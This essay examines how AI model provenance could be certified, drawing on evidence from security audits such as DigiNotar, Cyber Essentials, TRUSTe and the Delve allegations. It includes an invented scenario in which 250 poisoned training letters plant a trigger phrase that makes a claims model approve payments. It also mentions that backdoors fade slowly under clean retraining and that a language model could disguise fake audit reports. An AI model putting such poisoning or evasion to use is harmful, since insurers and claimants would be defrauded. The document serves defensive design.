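| Claim | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The supplier | The auditor confirmed that the supplier holds the signing key |
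| Unchanged since | 1 March 2027, manifest 7c41… | Anyone can compare the hashes |
| Earlier models | One open model, a92e…, and no others | Training logs and a comparison of weights |
| Training data | 40,000 letters, manifest 91be…; the open model's own data is unknown | The auditor traced 60 letters |
| Process and control | One fine-tuning run; three people had access | Signed build record and interviews |

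Fairly Trained would refuse to certify this model because its parent doesn't qualify. If a provenance certifier did the same, hardly any model could get a certificate, since so few developers disclose their data. It seems better to certify what the auditor could establish and mark the rest "unknown".

An auditor with more money could check the training data and the process by replaying parts of the fine-tuning from a training transcript. Whether the auditor could also search the finished weights for a backdoor is a separate question.

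### What a change does to the certificate

Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer digits. If a certificate covers only the original model's hash, it doesn't apply to the compressed copy that the insurer runs. No published scheme seems to settle what should happen then, so the rules below are proposals.

| Change | New hash? | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
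| Copying the files to another server | No | None |
| Quantising, or converting to another format | Yes | The auditor repeats the conversion and adds the new hash if the results match |
| Editing the chat template | Yes | Somebody reads the new template before the auditor adds the new hash |
| Fine-tuning or merging | Yes | The result needs its own certificate, which names the old model as a parent |
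| Changing the system prompt | No | The history still holds, but any test results lapse |

It is easy to certify that a model was quantised from particular weights, because anyone with those weights, the same program and the same settings should be able to produce an identical file. The quantised model can still behave a little differently from the original, so the developer would have to repeat any performance tests.

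A system prompt is the instruction that a company puts before every conversation. It usually sits outside the model's files, so changing it does not change the hash. The model's origin also stays the same, but its answers may be quite different, and earlier test results no longer describe what customers get.

Developers will want an exemption for small fine-tunes, and the 250-document experiment is a good reason to refuse. If the rule waived a new audit when new data made up less than 1% of the total, an attacker could add 250 letters to the broker's 40,000, or about 0.6%, and stay under the limit. The need for a new audit depends on how many new documents there are and who could have written them.

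### Models that the buyer never downloads

With a hosted model, the insurer has no file to hash, and the provider may update the model every few weeks. Requiring a full audit for each update would lead the provider to update less often or give up on certification, but if no update required one, the certificate would soon describe a model no longer in use.

A workable compromise would be to audit the provider's release process and then check versions at random. The provider would give every version a dated name and enter its hash in a public log, with a short statement of what changed and any new parent model or dataset. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the weights. The provider would also log the hash of any system prompt it adds. An address that always points to the newest version should not be certified, because it refers to different models at different times.

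The insurer would still have to trust that the server runs the version it names, or else rely on hardware attestation and statistical tests.

### Expiry and withdrawal

A certificate about a model's history can reasonably expire, because the evidence for that history can weaken even though the history doesn't change. Someone may find an undeclared parent model, the developer may lose its records, or the signature scheme may turn out to be forgeable.

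Certifiers in other industries have established routines for rechecking certificate holders. The Rainforest Alliance uses three-year certificates with yearly audits, and its certifiers make surprise visits to 10% of certificate holders. A published model file doesn't change as a farm's practices can, so its yearly check could be short. The auditor would ask whether the developer still holds the records and can be reached, and whether anyone has reported a fault. A hosted model can change, so it would need a full audit every year.

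Withdrawing a certificate achieves little unless buyers hear about it, since a copy on the supplier's website will still look valid. The certifier could publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes, and the program that loads the model could check it each time. The program also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. An attacker who blocks the list can shut down the insurer's system if the program refuses to load the model, or keep a recalled model running if the program loads it anyway. For claims letters, it is probably about right to keep running the model for a day and then stop.

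The list also needs an entry for faults in models whose certificates are accurate. If a certificate correctly states that the training data came from the broker, and somebody later finds that the data is poisoned, the certifier has nothing to retract, but buyers still need a warning.

### One model from release to recall

This invented example follows the insurer's model through its first year, as if all these rules were in force.

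The supplier releases version 1.0 in March with the certificate above. In April it publishes a quantised copy, which the insurer installs. The auditor repeats the conversion, gets the same hash and adds it to the certificate. In June the supplier fine-tunes the model on 5,000 new letters and calls the result version 1.1. Version 1.1 gets its own certificate, with version 1.0 as its parent.

In September the broker discovers that a former employee inserted an odd phrase into 250 of the original letters and labelled them all "pay". The auditor traced 60 letters in March and found nothing wrong, but a sample of that size had only a 31% chance of including any of the 250. Tracing 475 letters would have raised the chance to 95%, but this step of the audit would have cost the supplier about eight times as much.

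The broker reports the dataset's hash, 91be…, to the certifier. The certifier searches its register for every model that lists this dataset, directly or through a parent, and finds version 1.0, the quantised copy and version 1.1. It also finds a model that another customer built from 1.0 and registered. It misses a merged model that somebody uploaded to Hugging Face without naming any parents.

The next morning the insurer's program blocks the model from loading, and staff sort the letters by hand. They also search for the phrase in every claim the model has approved since April. Without the certificate, the insurer would have relied on the supplier to report the problem, and the supplier might not have known which customers had the quantised copy.

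The supplier wants to repair version 1.1 by training it further on clean letters, which is quick, but the certifier should refuse because the supplier couldn't know when it had trained the model enough. When Souly and colleagues tried continued clean training, their backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. The supplier instead goes back to the open model, removes the 250 letters, trains again and releases version 2.0 with a new certificate.

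A supplier could do some of this today, including signing the files and repeating the conversion. The register and the automatic refusal would have to be built, and both depend on developers naming their parent models, which most currently don't do.

### Small developers and volunteers

Reviewing documents is cheap. Fairly Trained charges a developer with less than $100,000 in revenue $650 for the first year, and one with more than $10 million pays $6,500. Tracing costs far more, because an auditor who spends 20 minutes on each of 475 letters needs about four working weeks, or roughly $24,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A hobbyist wouldn't pay that much, though the insurer's supplier could.

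Open models are difficult to certify for reasons besides money. A volunteer who compresses models in their spare time has no company to sign a contract with a certifier, keep records for years or answer questions during a recall. Some developers have deleted their accounts and can't be found.

California's AB 412 would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that this information often doesn't exist, and that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. Provenance is easier to certify, because a developer can record where it got a page without knowing who owns the copyright. The concern about large companies still applies, though, because they can spread the cost of an audit over millions of customers.

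The usual reply is graded levels, like those SLSA uses for build records. At the lowest level, a developer would sign its files, name the parent models and datasets it knows about, and write "unknown" for the rest. A site like Hugging Face could check the form automatically and for free. At the next level, an outsider would review the documents. Only the highest level would require tracing samples to their source.

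If certifiers graded each claim separately, the volunteer could earn the highest grade for quantisation just by publishing the program and settings, because anyone could then repeat that step. This is true even though the original model's data remains unknown. A single overall grade would give a faithful copy a similar grade to a file of unknown origin.

The levels only limit costs if buyers accept the lower ones. Purchasing departments have little reason to accept them, because nobody is penalized for demanding too much paperwork. If large customers asked for the highest level by default, small developers would face the full cost. Buyers could instead match the level to the use, and a company that depends on a volunteer's model could pay for the audit itself and publish the result. The auditor could still only work from surviving records, so if the developer has deleted the training data,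 the entry on the certificate will have to remain "unknown".

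## Whether certified organisations are more secure

Fairly Trained certifies that a model's developer had permission to use its training data, but nobody seems to certify the rest of a model's provenance, so there is no record of how well such certificates work. Certificates for ordinary computer security have existed for decades, so they can be used to test the third premise of the argument for certification, that what auditors see is relevant to the claim. If it is, organisations with a certificate should suffer fewer break-ins than similar organisations without one, but surprisingly few people have checked whether they do.

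### ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches

No published study seems to compare how often companies with and without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate suffer breaches. *Economics of Assurance* (2015) found that the techniques assessors rely on "remain largely unstudied" as a whole. Mirtsch et al. (2021) also found little research on how companies manage information security.

Researchers have mostly measured things other than security. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* looked at share prices after 111 public announcements that a company had obtained the certificate. It estimated how the shares would have moved without the news, given the rest of the market, and treated the difference as the effect of the news. The average difference was positive and statistically significant. Investors evidently liked the news, but they can't inspect a company's servers any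 better than the insurer can. They may have expected the certificate to win customers who insist on one.

Mirtsch et al. surveyed 125 respondents about why organisations adopt the standard, what impacts they experience and what obstacles they meet. The answers are useful to a company deciding whether to apply. But people who have put months of work into a certificate are poor judges of whether it was worth it, and their impressions can't replace a count of security incidents.

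The boldest claim comes from PECB, a company that earns money from certification, in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The absence described in the title is weak evidence that certification improves security, because few companies were certified. By PECB's figures, about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014. If 2% of the companies large enough to suffer a record breach were certified, and the certificate made no difference, a list of the 20 largest breaches would contain no certified company about 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

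ISO/IEC 27001 may well prevent some breaches, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. But there is little data, so a buyer who assumes it does is relying on the plausibility of the standard's requirements.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Better figures exist for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with a much shorter list of requirements: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who has access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. At the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. A certificate lasts one year.

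The most quoted result comes from the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech in which the cybersecurity minister said that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme works. An earlier figure has a clearer comparison group. An official 2023 review, cited in CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), found 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

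Certified organisations may be more secure because careful organisations choose to certify. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million that could have applied, so those that did are unlikely to be typical.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, supports the objection. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. The holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. The evaluation suggests that holders are more aware of the risks, but worried organisations may also be more likely to apply. Holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the five controls without the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that these holders may have been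 more security-minded to begin with, or overconfident.

Suppose the certificate has no effect, every certified organisation is careful, and every uncertified one is careless. For this difference in care to explain the whole 92%, careless organisations would have to make claims 12.5 times as often as careful ones. For the 80% figure, the multiple would be five. If half of the uncertified organisations were careful too, those multiples would rise to 24 and 9.

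Gaps that large are possible, but if "careful" means installing updates and limiting access, anyone raising this objection accepts that the controls work and disputes only whether the certificate caused anyone to adopt them.

Other differences between certified and uncertified organisations would undermine the figures more. Certification bodies often include free insurance with the certificate, so some holders may forget they have it and never claim. An uncertified organisation with the same policy presumably had to seek it out, perhaps because it expected trouble. Two percentages are not enough to separate these effects.

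It doesn't matter much to a buyer whether certification makes suppliers careful or careful suppliers are the ones who apply, because a certified supplier is likely to be more careful either way. The difference matters to a government that wants every company to certify, because making careless companies complete a questionnaire may not make them careful. It also matters to buyers once large customers demand the certificate, since careless suppliers then have a reason to get one too.

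Technical evidence for the controls themselves is stronger. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none without the controls. The study counted vulnerabilities, not break-ins. It also shows what the controls do once they are in place, and a self-assessment can't guarantee that they are.

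Using survey data from Israeli firms, economists also found that adopting more security controls reduced the chance of a breach. Firms often buy protection after a breach, which can make well-protected firms look more prone to breaches. To correct for this, the economists used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive to isolate protection that a past breach had not prompted.

### What Common Criteria evaluations left out

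An accurate certificate can also mislead buyers who assume the evaluators examined more than they did. This has been a persistent problem with Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security.

Common Criteria grew out of an older American scheme in which government engineers examined each product themselves, often for two or three years. To cut costs and delays, its designers let commercial laboratories, paid by the vendor, do most evaluations. The vendor writes a security target, a document that states which configuration the laboratory will evaluate and which threats the product should resist. The laboratory then checks the product against that document. No laboratory can test every configuration against every threat, so the document has to set limits, but the vendor has good reason to choose easy ones.

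Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, collected examples from this and similar schemes in 2009:

| Product | Scheme | What the evaluation covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT | Common Criteria | Workstations without disks | The way most people used Windows NT |
| Iceland's national medical database | Common Criteria | Standard protections such as passwords and audit logs | Ways to deduce facts about a patient from permitted queries |
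| High-security locks | US lock standards | Resistance to picking for a set time | "Bumping" the lock open with a cut-down key and a soft hammer |
| IBM 4758, a device that guards cryptographic keys | US government standard FIPS 140 | The hardware | The software running on it |

The IBM device was the first product to reach the highest level of its scheme, which meant that no known method could extract the keys. But Anderson and other Cambridge researchers extracted keys by attacking the software. The certificate was still accurate because it covered only the hardware. Most of IBM's customers didn't know this, and Anderson and Fuloria add that IBM made little effort to tell them.

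British banks used misleading wording too, describing the terminals where shoppers type their PINs as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the requirements, tampering with one terminal should cost an attacker at least $25,000, but researchers found the two most common models trivial to hack. GCHQ, the agency responsible for the scheme in Britain, replied that nobody had certified the terminals. A laboratory had only evaluated them, and the banks' trade association had kept the laboratory's name and report confidential.

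These examples show that a buyer can't judge a certificate without reading what the evaluators agreed to test. They are old, and Common Criteria has changed since, so they don't show how often its certificates mislead people today.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. It issued digital certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It held an auditor's certificate to show that it could do this safely.

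PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) issued that document on 1 November 2010, confirming that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" complied with European standards for certificate authorities. The document was valid for three years, with an audit every year.

Less than eight months later, on 17 June 2011, an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, on 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that issued digital certificates, and on 10 July produced the first false one. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates. In August, somebody used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

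Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, found basic weaknesses, including outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines investigated. One weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. Those servers stood in a physically very secure room, which a visiting auditor would have seen, but Prins found strong signs that they could be reached from the company's management network.

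*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, and suggests that such audit schemes may need revision. People disagree about what went wrong with the audits. According to *The After-effects of the DigiNotar Crisis* (Jager, 2018), the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the audits checked only whether management systems met the required norms, and were not specific enough for a company with DigiNotar's responsibilities. On this account, the auditor's certificate was accurate but covered too little.

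A commentator in the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2011) argued instead that DigiNotar had not met the standard, but did not accuse the auditor. The commentator pointed out that an audit covers only one moment in time and proposed independent security tests several times a year.

Some evidence suggests that DigiNotar's security problems predated the audit, though its security could instead have deteriorated afterwards. The security company F-Secure reported signs that hackers had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009. Prins had not yet investigated this, but thought the traces had probably been copied from an earlier web server. If so, the traces were there when PricewaterhouseCoopers issued its certificate.

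The certificate also discouraged further checks. Jager reports that the two Dutch government bodies responsible for DigiNotar relied on the audits and did not regularly carry out their own. After the breach, the government announced yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Such a test could have exposed DigiNotar's weak password, which a review of its password policy might miss.

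### Why researchers rarely measure outcomes

PricewaterhouseCoopers examined DigiNotar's controls, which are the precautions it took. The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials measure an outcome, which is how often something went wrong. Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. That estimate can draw on both kinds of evidence, including how people built the system and statistics on breaches and insurance claims.

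Outcomes are what buyers care about, but auditors can check controls on any working day, whereas serious breaches are rare. Suppose that 2% of uncertified organisations suffer one each year and that certification cuts this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need this many organisations in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

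In an example where certification halves the risk of a breach, groups the size of those in the Cyber Essentials survey would have about 6 breaches among the certificate holders and 10 among the others. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

Many breaches also stay hidden. DigiNotar discovered the first false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. It revoked those it found and believed it had contained the problem. The false Google certificate became public in late August only because Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on Google's own sites and warned a user in Iran. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had tampered with them, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out misuse.

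Comparing organisations by their reported breaches gives a distorted picture of security, because an organisation with good monitoring finds and reports more of its breaches. If certification improves monitoring, certified organisations could appear less secure than organisations that fail to detect breaches.

Security outcomes also depend on which companies attackers choose to target. Jager reports that the intruder chose DigiNotar because it had a good reputation and major browsers trusted it. A certificate that makes a company more trusted can also make it a more attractive target, so a certified company may suffer more attacks than a little-known, badly defended one.

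### Why critics and defenders disagree

Anderson and Fuloria start from the economic problem that sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay the full price for a good one. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and mostly bad cars remain. A certificate can solve this only if it costs the seller of a good product less than the seller of a bad one. Otherwise, certification may attract the worst sellers, as one study of a privacy seal for websites found.

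They also ask who pays when a certified product fails. Banks in some countries used security claims about chip-and-PIN cards to argue that customers must have been careless with their PINs, which shifted the cost of fraud onto customers and shops. The banks then had less reason to fix the system. Anderson and Fuloria report that card fraud in Britain rose by half in the three years after its introduction, and they blame these incentives. (Other causes could have contributed.)

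They thought certification could still work for industrial control systems, because the companies that own power stations and factories bear the losses, understand the equipment and can refuse to buy it. They recommended that these owners lead the process, and that certifiers examine how vendors handle updates as well as the product on the day of the test.

Defenders of Cyber Essentials can reply that it avoids some of these mistakes because its aims are limited. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) designed it to protect against attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. When outside experts suggested many more controls, the NCSC considered whether each would make a tangible difference against such attacks and how much it would add to the cost, and kept the original five.

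DigiNotar supports the defenders' case. The intruder got in through known flaws in outdated software, and the list of five controls includes updates, malware protection and better control of access. The intruder also had custom tools and might have found another way in, but that would have been harder.

Another argument for audits is that they force organisations to find out what they own, including forgotten servers that need updating. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 85% of certificate holders said the scheme had improved their understanding of security risks, and 88% said it had improved their understanding of the steps they could take to reduce them. These are their own opinions, but audits could plausibly help in this way even if no customer reads the certificate.

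The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different certificates. The evidence supports certificates based on a short list of specific precautions that an assessor can test much more than it supports certificates for management systems, or for products whose vendors choose what to test.

### Lessons for model provenance

The case for basic controls applies fairly well to AI. A short list of controls might require a company to verify signatures, compare hashes, avoid file formats that can run code, and record every model's parent. This would stop some of the crude attacks on Hugging Face users, such as the fake copies of Qwen2, provided the company required the real developer's signature. Since Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that programmers routinely check hashes or signatures, even a modest scheme could help.

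The benefit of taking an inventory should carry over to AI models too, and may be larger. Most companies can list their servers with some effort, but many would struggle to list the models they run and the datasets used to build them.

The insurance figures don't apply to poisoned data or backdoors. A company that suffers an ordinary attack often notices, because its files are locked or its money is gone. If a backdoor makes the insurer's model approve a few extra claims, the insurer may never notice. A certification scheme could therefore stop no backdoors at all, and the companies it certifies could still file very few insurance claims.

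Narrow scope is likely to be a worse problem for models. A certificate for the weights could leave out the chat template, much as IBM's left out the software, and a buyer would need some technical knowledge to notice. The insurer has one of the advantages Anderson and Fuloria look for, because it bears the loss if the model approves false claims. But it lacks the expertise and bargaining power of a company that runs power stations.

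DigiNotar's failure also matters for signed models, because a developer can use a certificate from the same kind of authority to link its name to its signing key. ENISA counted about 600 authorities that a browser would trust, any of which could issue a certificate for any website. If the insurer's software accepted a similar list, an attacker who broke into any one of them could sign a model in a developer's name. The insurer can avoid this by accepting only the key or authority that the developer normally uses, which is similar to the extra check that exposed the false Google certificate.

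Provenance is easier to certify than security in one respect. An audit only shows how things stood when it was done, and a company's defences can weaken the next day, but the history of a published model file doesn't change.

Outsiders can also measure some of the outcomes. If a certifier declared the parents of 500 open models, researchers could compare each model's weights with those of other well-known models and count the undeclared parents they found. They would miss some parents, especially those of distilled models, so the count would give a minimum error rate for the certifier. Nobody seems to have such a figure for ISO/IEC 27001. No comparable test exists for claims about training data.

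## Whether auditors can be relied on

Good requirements protect nobody if auditors pass companies that don't meet them. The fourth premise of the argument for certification is that auditors report truthfully, but the applicant chooses and pays the auditor. The insurer relies on the result but has no say in who does the audit or who pays for it.

An auditor gains from passing an unsound client if:

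fees from keeping the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose failing a client would cost an auditor $30,000 in future fees, and being exposed as a fraud would cost it $1 million in lost business (both figures are invented). Issuing a false certificate is then profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 3%. The chance could easily be lower for claims about training data, which hardly anyone can check afterwards. Most auditors presumably wouldn't lie for $30,000, but applicants can shop around for one that would.

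Buyers could make exposure more likely by reading audit reports closely, but there seems to be no good survey of how many do. The chief executive of Coverbase, a vendor in this field, wrote in Corporate Compliance Insights that corporate buyers demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it.

### A seal that attracted worse websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seal meant anything. According to Livingston, he looked up about 515,000 of the most visited websites in SiteAdvisor, a service whose programs checked sites' downloads for spyware and gave each site a single-use email address to see which sites led to spam.

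| Websites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor rated bad |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the study | About 515,000 | 2.5% |
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 5.4% |
| Sites with the BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 1.1% |

The odds that a site in the study was fine were 39 to 1. For sites with the TRUSTe seal, they were only about 17.5 to 1, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor less confident in a site.

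In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2006) argues that trust seals are prone to adverse selection, which means that an offer attracts the people the seller would least like to have. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier's checks are too weak to keep dubious sites out, those sites will be overrepresented among seal holders. Edelman also points out that certifiers earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away.

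TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. On average 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and every site that did had to change something first. This shows that TRUSTe did some work, but a certifier can reject 12% of a bad group of applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that it certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. A site could follow its privacy policy and still send a lot of email. But few visitors would have read the seal so narrowly. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The gap between certified and uncertified sites remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

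BBBOnline, the rival seal in the study, also charged applicants, between $225 and $5,000 a year according to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, yet only 3 of its 284 sites were bad. Its sites may have been no better than average, since 284 average sites would include three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time by chance, but they were clearly better than TRUSTe's. So a certifier can charge applicants and still keep bad ones out.

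A badge for models would face the same problem. Well-known laboratories hardly need one, but an unknown uploader like Mir2k would find it very useful.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman could only observe which sites had a seal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on the auditors themselves and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

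The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
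- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing more honest auditors.

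The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest cut compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The pollution limits and penalties had not changed. Plants cut their emissions because the regulator was now likely to receive a true report.

This is the best evidence available on the fourth premise, and it counts against assuming that auditors are truthful by default. It doesn't show that 52 out of 100 ISO certificates are false, because Gujarat's auditors worked in one Indian state around 2010 and, unlike certification bodies, had no peer reviewers or accreditation body watching them at work. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of each change, because the plants got them as a package.

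Gujarat's regulator also had the advantage that anyone with the right instrument could measure the soot in a chimney again. A certifier of training data would lack this advantage because no instrument shows which web pages went into a model.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American startup, of producing false audits on an industrial scale. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. Two students dropped out of MIT to found it, and according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million.

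DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company gave customers ready-made evidence of things that never happened, including minutes of board meetings and records of security incident exercises. Delve then allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent the reports to firms that signed them without checking. The accusers, who said they worked for Delve's customers, had obtained hundreds of draft reports through a spreadsheet that Delve had left public.

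The text of the drafts is stronger evidence than the group's account of its experience. Of 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same awkward sentence about security software. Some drafts included the auditor's tests and verdict before the customer had described its systems.

The most telling detail is that 259 draft Type II reports all stated that no customer had left and that the auditor couldn't test how the company announces significant staffing changes, because there hadn't been any. A Type II report covers how a company's controls worked over a period, here about three months. Even if each company had a 90% chance of going three months without a significant staffing change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

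Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied all the main allegations. It said that Delve doesn't issue reports, that licensed and independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It also said that the board minutes and policies were templates customers were supposed to edit, and argued that companies following the same standard will naturally have similar reports.

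The last point explains the shared sentences reasonably well, but not 259 identical statements about what had happened inside different companies. Delve's best defence is that these were drafts. If auditors later did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions, the drafts would be sloppy but the final reports could be sound. To settle this, somebody would have to compare the drafts with the signed versions and the auditors' working papers. DeepDelver says auditors signed the template unchanged and one customer passed despite adopting false evidence, but the accusers are anonymous and admit misleading their own customers.

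Delve later changed its tone. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and stopped all automation that touched the audits. Kaushik also said that the accuser was an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data, but even if that is true, it doesn't make the reports any more accurate.

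Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, dropped it. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the allegations, so it remains unproven that Delve or its auditors committed fraud.

The accusers say that quite a few of their large customers simply ticked a box without ever opening the report. A few demanding buyers did more to expose the problem than the audit had, because they asked for the evidence behind the report, such as the results of a penetration test that had never taken place. Some of those deals fell through.

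### Malware in LiteLLM

Days after the accusations appeared, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, the package that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM's website described the company as certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work. Many people understandably linked the two stories. TechInformed gives the sequence of events:

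1. On 19 March, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. The attacker also redirected some of the version labels that users rely on to fetch Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's automated release process ran Trivy. The process didn't insist on one exact version, and it picked up a compromised one.
3. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored where programs in that process could read them.
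4. On 24 March, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. They searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and secret keys, and sent them to the attacker.
5. PyPI blocked the two releases after about 40 minutes.

The malware in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even if the user hadn't opened LiteLLM. A researcher at the company FutureSearch noticed it because a bug in the malware made machines crash. If the attacker had been more careful, the releases could have stayed up much longer.

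A week later, people were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would be roughly 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions. LiteLLM's cloud service and official Docker image weren't affected because neither used the PyPI releases.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused new releases, hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and published the hashes of versions it had checked. On 30 March the chief executive announced that the company would seek both certifications again, this time with Vanta, a competitor of Delve (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). It has since completed the SOC 2 half of that plan. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* states that an independent auditor validated the new report, but it doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO/IEC 27001.

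### Would a sound audit have stopped it?

It is tempting to conclude that false audits led to the malware, but this runs together two questions that have separate answers.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether LiteLLM's original documents were sound. The accusations are about Delve's general practice, and a careful company would start again with a new auditor whether or not the old audit was bad.

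Even an excellent audit might not have examined the process that failed. A SOC 2 report covers a system the company describes, which for a software business is often its cloud service. LiteLLM's cloud service was fine. If the original report covered only that service, an honest auditor could have given a clean opinion without looking at how the company released its free package.

If the release process was in scope, a good auditor had a fair chance of finding some of the weaknesses. SOC 2 has a criterion for managing supplier risks, which could include those from a third-party scanner. Auditors also ask about things like publishing credentials that many programs can read. But neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to pin the exact version of every tool it uses, and an auditor might well have counted LiteLLM's use of Trivy, a security scanner, in its favour.

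No yearly audit could have caught the compromise of Trivy itself, which happened five days before the malicious releases. A technical rule requiring a copy of Trivy with a known hash would have worked better, because LiteLLM's release process would have rejected the altered version. Selecting a version by its label would have been less safe, because the attacker had redirected some of the labels.

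### How the accountants responded

The profession had seen some of this coming. In February 2026, a month before the accusations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described software vendors that promised a SOC 2 report within weeks or even hours and passed their customers to networks of small accounting firms. An auditor at Schellman said that you could compare any five reports from such firms and find them identical apart from the logo. (Schellman competes with these firms on quality and charges accordingly.)

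These vendors give auditors a stronger incentive to pass clients. A small audit firm that fails an ordinary client risks losing one fee, but if the client came from a vendor that refers hundreds of others, the firm could lose most of its income. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went through two audit firms.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for SOC 2 and oversees peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the institute has told reviewers since May that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm works suspiciously fast, reviewers should compare several of its reports, often about five, to see whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. Identical reports don't meet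 professional standards, and a firm that produces them may have to let outsiders review its finished work.

The guidance doesn't name Delve or rule on the case. Reviewers who follow it would catch reports like the leaked drafts by reading any two of them side by side. This may not work for long, because to avoid detection, a firm can have a language model reword each report and invent a different staffing change for each company. Reviewers would then have to check whether the tests took place, which takes much longer than comparing documents.

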